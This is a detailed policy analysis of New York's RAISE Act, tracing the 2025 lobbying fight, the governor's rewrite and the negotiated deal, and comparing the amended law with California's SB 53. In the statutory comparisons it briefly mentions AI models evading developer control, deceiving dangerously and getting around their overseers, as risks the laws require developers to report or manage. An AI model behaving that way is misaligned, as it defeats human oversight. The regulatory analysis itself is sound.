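A more plausible version of the objection was that the bill would cause harm indirectly. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter to the legislature, argued that companies might hesitate to deploy advanced AI in New York, which would deprive businesses there of useful tools. That seems unlikely for duties that cost so little to meet. Critics also feared that developers would stop publishing the weights of their best models, on which many researchers and startups rely. This was a real possibility because the bill exposed developers of open models to more legal risk than their competitors, as the earlier discussion of misuse showed.

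Some of the criticism concerned provisions that no longer existed. The sponsors had removed the audits on 9 June, but New York investors still complained in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* that the bill would give great power to an unproven auditing industry, and the American Innovators Network's campaign warned of "external review". The confusion extended beyond opponents. WRVO still described a third-party review four days after the vote, and traders on Manifold's larger market were told that the bill protected whistleblowers, although those protections had also been removed.

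#### A patchwork of state laws

The patchwork argument was that companies would have to follow up to fifty sets of rules if each state wrote its own. Julie Samuels, president of Tech:NYC, told WRVO that her group did not oppose all state regulation but would prefer a national standard. Bores agreed that a federal law would be best, but told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists". Gounardes doubted that Congress could pass anything. Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, made the same reply to claims that New York should wait.

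In June, the best evidence that Congress would act was the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives had passed in May. The ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal standard, and Congress never adopted it, as the Disruptive Competition Project, an industry-backed policy site, noted. The sponsors had the stronger argument as long as the choice was between a New York law and waiting for a federal one.

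After SB 53, Hochul could reduce the patchwork by copying California, without waiting for Congress. It is debatable how much that would have saved companies. Where New York's rule was tighter, a developer could have satisfied both states by following New York's, for instance by meeting its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Differences in definitions would have caused more trouble. SB 53's threshold was about 50 deaths or serious injuries, half the June bill's, so a company would have had to assess the same risk twice. These costs would have been modest for a company that trained $100 million models, and they were a much better reason to align the definitions than to remove the deployment ban.

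#### Regulating models or their uses

Samuels also wanted rules for particular uses, such as AI in health care decisions, instead of the bill's general duties on developers. According to National Law Review, the economist Will Rinehart made a similar case in *City Journal*, arguing that misuse comes from human intent and that content filters improve faster than a legal checklist can.

Rules on use have a clear advantage when the user is a hospital or an employer, because the state can inspect it and the harm is familiar. They do less to prevent the dangers the bill was written for. Someone trying to make a biological weapon is already breaking the law, and another rule will not deter them. If thieves copy a model's weights, or if a model acts without anyone's instruction, only the developer could have prevented it. Encode similarly argued that foundation models (large general-purpose models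 on which others build products) differ from electricity, whose harms mostly occur far downstream and in forms unlike the original technology.

#### Vague terms and Anthropic's reservations

The criticism that was hardest to dismiss came from a company that generally favoured regulation. After the vote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that his company had given feedback on the bill and still had concerns. He called some of its key definitions "overly broad/unclear", a remark that the Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense* later used in its own case against the bill. Clark had three further objections:

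- The state might penalise a company for a deficient safety plan without first giving it a chance to correct the plan.
- The broad definition of a safety incident, combined with the 72-hour deadline, could lead to many unnecessary reports.
- Fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations posed "a real risk to smaller companies".

Clark did not ask Hochul to veto the bill. He said that ideally the country would have a single rule, but that without federal action Anthropic would keep engaging with state bills, which should focus narrowly on transparency. SB 53 came much closer to that focus than the June bill did.

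Bores replied sharply in public that the bill covered only very few, rich companies, that courts normally reserve maximum fines for severe violations, and that financial firms in New York already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. He argued that letting companies correct violations before enforcement would leave the law with little force. If a company could always comply after being caught, it would have little reason to comply earlier.

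Bores was right about smaller companies, and Clark's claim about them was close to the trade groups' advertising. Clark made a fair point about the definitions, which Bores did not address in his reply. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", though he added that many laws have this problem. Legislatures can replace vague terms with clearer ones, so this too was mainly an argument for amending the bill.

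### Lobbying and public opinion

Lobbying against the bill started before the vote. Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo opposing it, and Bores said on 13 June that the firm had been calling legislators. He told Transformer that he had sent the leading AI companies an early draft about a year before and a second in December 2024. He said some gave detailed comments, while others, in particular Californian venture capital groups, offered no edits and later spent heavily to defeat the bill.

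The best figures concern the American Innovators Network, whose state disclosures and advertising records Transformer examined in October:

| Item | Amount | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying contracts in New York, 2025 | more than $250,000 | no figure |
| Google ads on the RAISE Act | almost $60,000 | shown over 6 million times since late June |
| Facebook ads, June to early August | $57,000 to almost $70,000 | shown about 2 million times |

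The contracts covered AI regulation in New York generally, and some of the Facebook ads were about other bills, so the whole sum cannot be attributed to the RAISE Act. One contract was for "hyperlocal activation services", which included organising petitions and recruiting people to speak up for responsible AI. Some of the Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. Ads on X warned that overregulation could wipe out thousands of technology jobs. X does not publish what advertisers spend.

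These sums were useful in Albany but small for the industry. The whole known campaign cost less than 4% of the maximum fine for a single first violation. On the supporters' side, Bores held an AI-themed fundraiser for Hochul in October that brought in about $250,000, *The New York Times* reported, roughly as much as the network's lobbying contracts. Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Bores's campaign for Congress, was only beginning its much larger spending.

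Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought his bill to protect children online two years earlier. That bill became law, so heavy lobbying was poor evidence that Hochul would veto the RAISE Act, but it did suggest she would hear many requests to change the act.

Public opinion seemed to favour the sponsors. In a poll published by Beacon Research on 9 June, 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act. The sponsors produced their final text the same day, so respondents must have been asked about an earlier version, which still included audits and whistleblower protections. Labour groups, some startups and investors, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also backed the Act.

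Mowshowitz, who cited the poll in support of the bill, admitted that voters paid very little attention to the issue. When most people first hear of a bill from a pollster, their answers depend heavily on the pollster's short description. The 84% figure suggested that a veto would be unpopular if voters noticed it, but it gave Hochul much less reason to keep the June text, because very few of those voters would have known whether the law she signed still contained a deployment ban.

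## December 2025: the governor's rewrite, the negotiation and the signature

Hochul left the RAISE Act almost until last. On Tuesday 9 December she called up a batch of 155 bills that did not include it (Capitol Confidential, an Albany news feed, 2025). She called up two more that night, and the RAISE Act was probably one of them, because Open States records its delivery that day. She then had until Saturday 20 December to act on it.

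The June bill would become law if Hochul neither signed nor vetoed it by the end of 20 December, so without a deal she would have to veto it to stop it. Reporters gave other deadlines. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) counted from Monday 8 December and gave the 19th. David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, thought she had until 31 December, which would have let her wait for the talks to finish.

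### The governor's text

Hochul opened talks on chapter amendments that same Tuesday by sending a redline, a copy of the bill marked with the changes she wanted, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. Two people who had read it told Transformer that she had replaced the entire RAISE Act with SB 53, almost word for word. Axios' sources said the same, Bloomberg Government viewed the proposed changes on 11 December, and City & State received a draft. Nearly everyone who described the talks did so anonymously, but there is little doubt about what Hochul first asked for.

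The governor's rewrite dropped the deployment ban. It replaced the compute-cost test for coverage with SB 53's revenue test and left out the clause on distilled models. It also adopted SB 53's longer deadline for reporting incidents and its lower fines. Dayen noticed a less obvious change, from a "protocol" that a developer had to write and follow to a "framework" describing its general approach.

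The accounts conflict on whether Hochul's text kept the duty to report security incidents. Axios' source listed it among the provisions she had removed, but SB 53 contains such a duty, and Dayen's sources found it in her text with the longer deadline. The Axios source probably meant the June bill's wider duty, which also covered warning signs. Transformer reported that under the new text, a company would have to report only after harm had occurred.

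One of Transformer's sources saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto". That is a fair account of the companies' obligations, because the large developers already had to comply with SB 53 in California, and a safety plan written for California covers the same model when New Yorkers use it. Signing the bill would mainly have given New York's attorney general the power to punish violations. But a second enforcer is worth having if California is slow to enforce its law or later weakens it, and a veto would have left the sponsors with no statute to build on.

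Hochul went further than the industry's lobby had asked, according to people who opposed her text. They told Transformer that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the June bill's wording to SB 53's in earlier talks with legislators, and that her text kept none of it. The group declined to comment. Its president, Julie Samuels, was by then publicly calling for New York to copy the California law, as WSKG's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* (2025) reported. Both accounts may be true, since a lobby can like parts of a bill and still prefer that two states have the same rules.

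Hochul did not publicly explain the rewrite. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said only that New York's approach "should be a model for the nation". Dayen pointed to recent fundraisers held for Hochul by Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months. The bill's supporters had also held fundraisers for her, and some of Dayen's sources suspected that she had delayed acting on the bill to collect from both sides. Devoe told Transformer that donations had no impact on government decisions. Since both sides gave, the fundraisers would explain the delay better than the direction of the rewrite. One of Transformer's sources suspected instead that she feared Leading the Future, the super PAC that began attacking Bores over the bill that week. A simpler explanation is that she was concerned about differing state rules, as she had said in September.

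### Trump's order against state AI laws

On the evening of 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the text of which is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It did not cancel any state law. As the law firm DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) explained, it relied on lawsuits and money:

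- The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had to publish a list of state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. States on the list would become ineligible for the remaining money in a federal broadband programme.
- Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

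The last of these came closest to the RAISE Act, because reporting was the core of every version of it.

At the signing, Trump complained that American companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states", according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI* reported that he named New York, California and Illinois as obstacles. Neither the June bill nor Hochul's text required companies to get state approval for a model.

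DLA Piper suggested that Hochul's rewrite might be an early case of a state changing a bill in light of Trump's order. She had sent the redline two days before he signed, so it cannot have been a response to the final text. But she knew roughly what was coming, because a draft had leaked on 20 November and Trump announced on 8 December that he would sign an order within days. That day Hochul told reporters it would be "devastating" if Washington took away the states' ability to protect their citizens. According to WSKG, she also acknowledged that the order was now part of her decision-making.

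If Hochul wanted protection from the federal government, it was doubtful that copying SB 53 would provide it. In *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden expected the Commerce Department to consider even the softened RAISE Act burdensome. A copy of SB 53 did seem a less likely target than the June bill, because the signed order named only Colorado's law, although the leaked draft had criticised California's. But Hochul could hardly have counted on that change on 9 December.

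The order probably also made a veto more awkward for her. In November she had accused the White House of trying to "shield big corporations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Vetoing her own state's AI safety bill a week after Trump signed the order would have made her seem to be doing what he wanted.

### From stalemate to deal

The sponsors objected publicly, with Gounardes writing on X that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure" of the companies behind Trump's policy. Three people told City & State that legislative leaders were privately unwilling to accept a straight copy of SB 53, and that Hochul's office had barely discussed a compromise since sending its text. The three sources thought she would probably veto the bill if that text was her last offer. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law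 After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) later also described the choice she gave legislators as the rewrite or a veto.

This seems to have been the first published forecast of a veto from people close to the talks. It was conditional and may have been partly a bargaining move, since anyone seeking concessions from Hochul had reason to signal that the legislature would rather lose the bill than accept her terms.

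By 16 December the two sides were talking again, and the deployment ban was a main point of dispute. Lobbyists told Hochul that its wording was vague and could stifle innovation. Bores compared AI developers to the tobacco companies, which learned before anyone else that cigarettes caused cancer but kept selling them. He said a company should not release a model if its own tests showed an unreasonable risk.

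The ban was easiest to justify in that case, but it also covered models that had passed their developer's tests. Limiting it to models that failed would have addressed much of the complaint about vagueness, though it would also have given companies a reason to test less.

Dozens of parents also lobbied Hochul to sign the bill with minimal changes. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, organised the effort. One of the parents was Mary Rodee, whose teenage son died by suicide in 2021 after an online extortion scam. The parents could speak with authority about how technology companies resist regulation, but the June bill dealt only with large-scale disasters and would not have covered a case like her son's.

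Hochul and the two sponsors reached their agreement on Friday 19 December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), and she signed the bill that day.

| Provision | June bill | Hochul's first text | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment ban | yes | no | no |
| Test for large developers | compute cost | revenue | revenue |
| Distilled models | covered | not covered | not covered |
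| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Safety plan | specific protections | general approach | detailed account |

The sponsors also won stronger wording on safety plans. Developers would have to explain how they "handle" risks instead of how they "approach" them, and describe their measures "in detail", according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. The wording matters because the law makes companies follow their own plans. If a plan says only that the company takes the risk of biological weapons seriously, the attorney general can hardly show that the company broke it, whereas she can check whether the company ran specific tests it promised to run before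 each release.

The deal also created an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that regulates banks and insurers. Fees from developers would fund the office, which could issue rules and would report on AI safety every year. The June bill had given no agency the power to write rules, so the office's rulemaking power was a gain for the sponsors.

They won mostly on what companies must tell the state and who supervises those companies. Hochul kept her terms on which companies the law would cover and whether it could stop them from releasing a model. City & State noted another loss, the June bill's requirement that companies report threats they believed to be imminent. The deal required a report only if a company reasonably believed an incident had already occurred.

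Hochul's concessions probably lost her little support in the industry, since a company with $500 million in revenue can meet a 72-hour deadline. If the legislators had refused the deal, they would have had to start again in January with a governor who had just vetoed their bill.

### The approval memorandum

Hochul gave her official reasons in Approval Memorandum 76 (listed in BillTrack50's *NY S06953*, 2025). According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity".

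This echoed the complaint about unclear definitions that Anthropic's Jack Clark made in June, but it explains only part of the deal. Hochul could have defined the vaguest term in the June bill, "unreasonable risk", but instead she removed the ban that depended on it. Her first draft was also less specific about safety plans than the June bill, and the sponsors had to negotiate the detail back in.

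The governor called the changes "certain clarifications", though they replaced most of the bill. In an extract printed in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, she wrote that developers would report incidents within 72 hours of having "made or reached the determination" that one had occurred. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors described a broader duty that applies whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

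Suppose a company's engineers find convincing signs of an incident on a Monday, and its formal investigation confirms it the following Monday. On the sponsors' account, the report would be due on the first Thursday. Read literally, the memorandum would make it due a week later, and a company could delay it further by investigating slowly. Legislators would have to resolve this discrepancy in the text they introduced in January.

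The memorandum also allowed a developer reporting an incident to describe the limits of its knowledge if an unaffiliated third party had modified the model involved. This would help companies that publish their models' weights, because they cannot see what others do with them. The provision deals only with what a report may contain and does not excuse anyone from making one, though Berman and Oberfield read it as softening liability.

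Hochul signed the June version of the bill, which still included the deployment ban and the $30 million fines. The rewrite was only an agreement at that point, and Schwartz (2026) warned clients of the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* that the enacted text did not yet include the revisions.

Several descriptions of the new law therefore combined different versions of the bill. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine listed an annual independent audit, which the sponsors had cut before the June vote. Levi and colleagues thought distilled models were still covered. Bloomberg Government wrote that developers would be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events enabled by their systems, but when Hochul's office announced the deal, it mentioned lawsuits only over missing reports and false statements.

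The starting date also depended on the version of the bill. Berman and Oberfield expected enforcement to begin 90 days after the signing, on 19 March 2026, but under the deal the law would start on 1 January 2027.

### Rival readings of the result

Hochul presented the law as both matching California's and going beyond it. In a statement quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, she said it built on SB 53 and created a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. On X she wrote that New York was "setting the national standard".

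Gounardes told City & State that the legislature had passed "the strongest law in the country". Bores said they had proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". Two months later, in his constituent newsletter *3rd Annual State of the District*, Bores (2026) called the RAISE Act the most comprehensive AI transparency and safety law in the country. Berman and Oberfield, however, concluded that the act did not go substantively further than SB 53.

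Berman and Oberfield were too harsh, since the 72-hour deadline, the higher fine for repeat violations and the new office all went beyond California's law. Gounardes had a good case on reporting and supervision, but the RAISE Act lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections, as MultiState pointed out. With only two such laws in the country, being the "strongest" also meant little. Bores's claim was more modest and easier to defend. Some in the industry had wanted no state to require more than SB 53 did. New York now required more, though not on the points they had fought hardest.

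The industry also had reason to be pleased. In Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), Samuels called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told *The New York Times* that they supported the law and that similar rules in two large states were good for policy overall. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, still preferred a single federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a funder of Leading the Future, which had spent the previous week advertising against the June bill. Anthropic's support was less surprising, since Clark had asked in June for state bills to focus narrowly on transparency, and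 the signed version largely did.

Supporters of the bill were divided. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) celebrated a "victory over Big Tech AI bullying". Monday Morning Memo's *Decision Time* (2025), from a lobbying firm, called the result a "historic win" for the firm's client, the Secure AI Project, and described the new regulator as perhaps the most important part. Levi and colleagues reported that other safety advocates complained the amendments had considerably watered down the bill. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, praised both states' laws but called them "the starting point, not the finish line".

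Reactions to the deal differed so much because people were comparing it with different things. The sponsors compared it with SB 53 and with Hochul's first text, the critics with the June bill, and the companies with the prospect of a different law in every state. The source who had seen little difference between signing and a veto was speaking of the first text. That objection was weaker by 19 December, because New York would have its own regulator and a much shorter reporting deadline. But the deal left out the deployment ban, which had been the main reason to expect a stricter law than California's.

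Trump's executive order could not have prevented a governor from signing a bill, but it threatened lawsuits and lost funding afterwards. Bores also said that the signing had defeated Trump's attempt to stop the bill by executive action, and Berman and Oberfield called it an ostensible act of defiance. Levi and colleagues thought a federal challenge likely but advised developers to start preparing to comply.

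## January to March 2026: the amended law compared with California's SB 53

Hochul had demanded a rewrite in return for signing the June bill, and the legislature took it up in January 2026. MultiState noted that the Assembly's version appeared on 6 January, the day before the session opened. Gounardes introduced the Senate's version, S8828, which became law, on 8 January. According to AI Law Wiki, a reference site on AI legislation, the Senate passed S8828 on 28 January by 58 to 1, the same margin as in June, and the Assembly passed it on 11 March. Hochul received it on 20 March and signed it on 27 March.

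The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the June bill's entire article of the General Business Law and replaces it with a new one. Most of the new article comes from SB 53, often word for word. The drafters even kept California's mention of wildfire forecasting as a benefit of AI. They kept a few provisions from the June bill, chiefly the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and added new ones on registration, fees and rulemaking.

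### Eight days under the June bill

The June bill was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after Hochul signed it. New York State Senate's *Severability* (2025), a page of the state's online statutes dated 26 December, gives that date. S8828 moved the start to 1 January 2027 but did not become law until 27 March, so on paper the June bill was in force from 19 to 26 March, eight days in all, with its deployment ban and $30 million fines. A large developer that learned of a reportable incident at noon on 20 March would have had to report it to the state by noon on 23 March.

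The gap looks like an accident of scheduling. The Assembly passed S8828 eight days before the deadline, but the bill reached Hochul the day after the deadline. The attorney general would have had little reason to exploit the gap, since she would have been asking a court to punish a company under a version of the law that the governor and both chambers had already agreed to replace.

S8828 handles the overlap awkwardly. Only the clause changing the start date took effect when Hochul signed. The bill does not repeal and replace the June article until 1 January 2027, so that article stayed on the books for the rest of 2026 without any force. A litigant could argue that a legislature cannot postpone the start of a law that has already taken effect, but a judge would probably reject that because the intention is plain. The state's compilation, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and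 Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), lists the new article as effective on 1 January 2027.

### The three texts

The comparison uses the copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws and policies.

| Provision | June bill | SB 53 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage test | model above 10^26 operations and $100 million; developer's total compute spending above $100 million; some distilled models | model above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | same as SB 53 |
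| Harm threshold | at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | protocol with protections that appropriately reduce risk | framework on how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | framework "in detail" on how it "handles" the same ten |
| Deployment ban | yes | no | no |
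| Incident definition | critical harm, or listed events showing increased risk | listed events causing death or injury, realised catastrophic risk, or dangerous deception by a model | same as SB 53 |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours from knowledge or reasonable belief | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| Internal-use reports | none | every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
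| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million; court orders | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
| Whistleblower section | no | yes | no |
| Regulator | none; reports go to the attorney general and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

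### What New York copied

Both laws mainly require a developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the precautions the developer takes when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased weights. Neither law sets the thresholds or prescribes the precautions.

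A developer can write a deployment ban into its own framework. If it says it will not release a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, and then releases one anyway, the attorney general of either state can seek a fine. Neither law itself provides for a court order against the release, although the June bill did.

Both laws also let a company change its framework, provided it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It could apparently relax a rule, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later, as long as it made no misleading statements about its compliance in the meantime. A company can therefore still abandon a safety commitment under either law if it discloses the change, although Bores had argued that a legal minimum would stop competition from eroding such commitments.

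The amended law also replaced the June bill's "critical harm" with SB 53's "catastrophic risk". This lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 51 and added a third possible cause, a model evading the control of its developer or user. But it narrowed the crimes that count when a model acts without human involvement, from almost any serious crime to only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. Neither definition covers an attack on a power grid that a human criminal directs with a model's help.

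The June bill left judges to decide how to treat dangerous information that people can get elsewhere. The amended law and SB 53 both exclude the risk from such information if the public can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. A developer cannot defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information.

The coverage test is now simpler because the cost of training no longer matters. The 10^26 operations include later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer by doing so, because the definition requires that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* likewise says the law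 does not apply to companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models.

Dropping the clause on distilled models reopened a loophole. A company could keep a large teacher model internal and release a student model distilled from it without publishing the transparency report that both laws require with each new frontier model, as long as the student's own training took no more than 10^26 operations. The company's framework would still cover the teacher, and the company would have to send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using the teacher internally.

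That last duty partly makes up for a narrower definition of "deploy". The June bill counted a company's own commercial use of a model as deployment, but the amended law, like SB 53, counts only making a model available to others. The amended law does require large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. A company with a very capable unreleased model therefore has to tell the state something about it, but the public may learn nothing specific.

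### Where New York is stricter

#### Incident reports

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. The amended law gives them 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Hochul's memorandum in December had described only the first trigger, and the sponsors' announcement only the second. The 72 hours should start once the developer has grounds for reasonable belief, as the sponsors described. A developer might argue that the word "or" lets it choose the later date, but the second trigger would then have no effect, since a company normally has grounds for belief before it reaches a formal conclusion.

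Levi and colleagues read California's law as covering only cases of definitive knowledge. On that reading, a company whose engineers find convincing signs of an incident on Monday 1 March 2027, and whose investigation confirms it on 8 March, would owe New York a report by Thursday 4 March but might not owe California one until 23 March. This reading may exaggerate the difference, because SB 53 does not define "discovering", and a court could decide that the company discovered the incident on 1 March. Even then, the California report would not be due until 16 March. The law firm Davis Polk treats the two states' reporting criteria as the same apart from the deadline, which overlooks New York's second trigger, the one that applies before an incident is confirmed.

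Both states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Hochul's memorandum also let developers describe the limits of what they knew about models that outsiders had modified, but S8828 has no such clause. The omission probably matters little, since a developer can still state those limits in its report and amend the report when it learns more.

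#### Frameworks "in detail"

The law includes the words "in detail" and "handles", which the sponsors had bargained for in December. Several law firms missed these differences from SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks identical. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White (2026) of the law firm Wiley, finds the same language in both laws, and Davis Polk says California's law also requires detail.

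The difference matters because New York's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant" document. A framework that California accepts could be too vague to comply in New York. The regulator or a court has yet to decide how much detail is enough. A company gains little from publishing two frameworks for the same models, so it will probably write one to New York's standard, and readers in California will get the extra detail too.

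New York also has more control over the reports on internal use. In California, a developer that does not want to report every three months can set another reasonable schedule and notify the state, while in New York the regulator has to agree to the change. Davis Wright Tremaine advises its clients to consider negotiating for fewer reports.

#### Registration and fees

New York's law imposes a registration duty that SB 53 does not. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This is the only remaining provision under which operating a model can itself be unlawful, and it applies regardless of how dangerous the model is.

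The statement must list the company's names, offices, three contacts and owners. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company only has to name holders of 50% or more, and most public companies have no such holder. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

The regulator will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The law does not make clear whether outsiders could also obtain the ownership details. It exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments from public-records requests but does not mention disclosure statements.

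The regulator can impose a civil penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, after a hearing, along with any unpaid fees. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company in this tier. But according to Pozza and colleagues, the attorney general can also sue over a missing disclosure statement, which could add as much as $1 million for a first violation.

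These sections contain two drafting errors. The daily penalty applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term the law never defines. The confidentiality clause protects internal-use assessments submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. SB 53 puts that duty in its transparency section, so the drafters probably copied California's cross-reference and didn't update it after moving the duty. The legislature's intent is still fairly clear in both cases.

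Large developers must cover the full cost of administering the law in "pro rata shares". The law does not specify whether those shares are equal or proportional to revenue. A split by revenue would put most of the cost on the largest companies. California charges developers no such fee.

#### Repeat violations

New York's maximum fine for a first violation matches California's, so its higher penalties only affect companies that violate the law again. If a large developer failed to publish one required document and failed to report two incidents, California could seek up to $3 million and New York up to $7 million. The June bill would have allowed $70 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, New York's $7 million maximum is 1.4% of revenue, a noticeable loss but unlikely to decide whether the company releases a valuable model.

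#### The power to add rules

The regulator's power to write rules could matter more than any of these differences. The regulator may adopt regulations "as needed" to implement the law and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. The law's examples include reporting information about an incident's aftermath and sending frameworks to the regulator. As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, SB 53 gives California's agency no comparable general power.

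California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only to designate federal reporting standards that developers may follow in place of the state's. New York's regulator can also designate them. A federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, so one with a 15-day deadline might qualify in California but not in New York. Davis Polk noted in the spring that no such federal standard existed.

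New York's regulator could recover by rule some of what the sponsors lost in December. The amended law drops the attorney general's right to see a company's safety plan almost unredacted, but it requires developers to keep unredacted copies for five years. A rule requiring developers to send those copies to the regulator would fit its power over how safety plans are transmitted.

It is much harder to see how a rule could bring back the deployment ban. The regulator may carry out the law and gather information, but the law contains no limit on dangerous releases.

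### What California has and New York lacks

The amended RAISE Act's largest omission is the whistleblower section that SB 53 adds to California's labour code. Under that section, a frontier developer may not stop certain employees from disclosing a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, and may not retaliate against them for doing so. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates on any investigation and inform their directors and officers every quarter.

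Employees can enforce these rights in court. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can also award the employee's legal fees.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who came across an alarming test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

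AI Law Wiki lists employee protections among the features of New York's amended law, but S8828 contains none. Bores replied that New York's labour law already covers most of the relevant conduct, but that covers protection from retaliation, not the anonymous reporting channel or the reports to directors that California requires. Those two requirements are the parts of California's section most likely to reveal a problem early. Most of the large developers are based in California, so many of their safety staff already have these protections. The gap mainly affects safety staff who work in New York.

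SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers. SB 53's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. New York left out that finding. From 2028, New York's regulator will publish an annual report that may recommend changes to any part of the law. This remit is broader than the California department's, but it does not require the regulator to review the thresholds.

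Several other clauses are peculiar to California:

- The act sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, once the state provides the money.
- Cities and counties may not add their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.
- The act gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.
- It encourages developers to report serious incidents involving models below the compute threshold, without requiring them to.

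New York has its own exemptions for academic research at accredited universities in the state and for Empire AI, the research consortium that Hochul supports. The June bill's exemption also covered universities outside New York. Stanford, whose annual revenue is far above $500 million, would count as a large frontier developer in both states if it trained a model of this size.

New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, whereas SB 53 has no explicit geographical limit. In practice this excludes few models, since a developer that offers one online to New Yorkers has deployed it there. MultiState suggested that the limit could still help the law survive a challenge under the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts how far a state may burden trade with other states.

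### Duties on every frontier developer, penalties only for large ones

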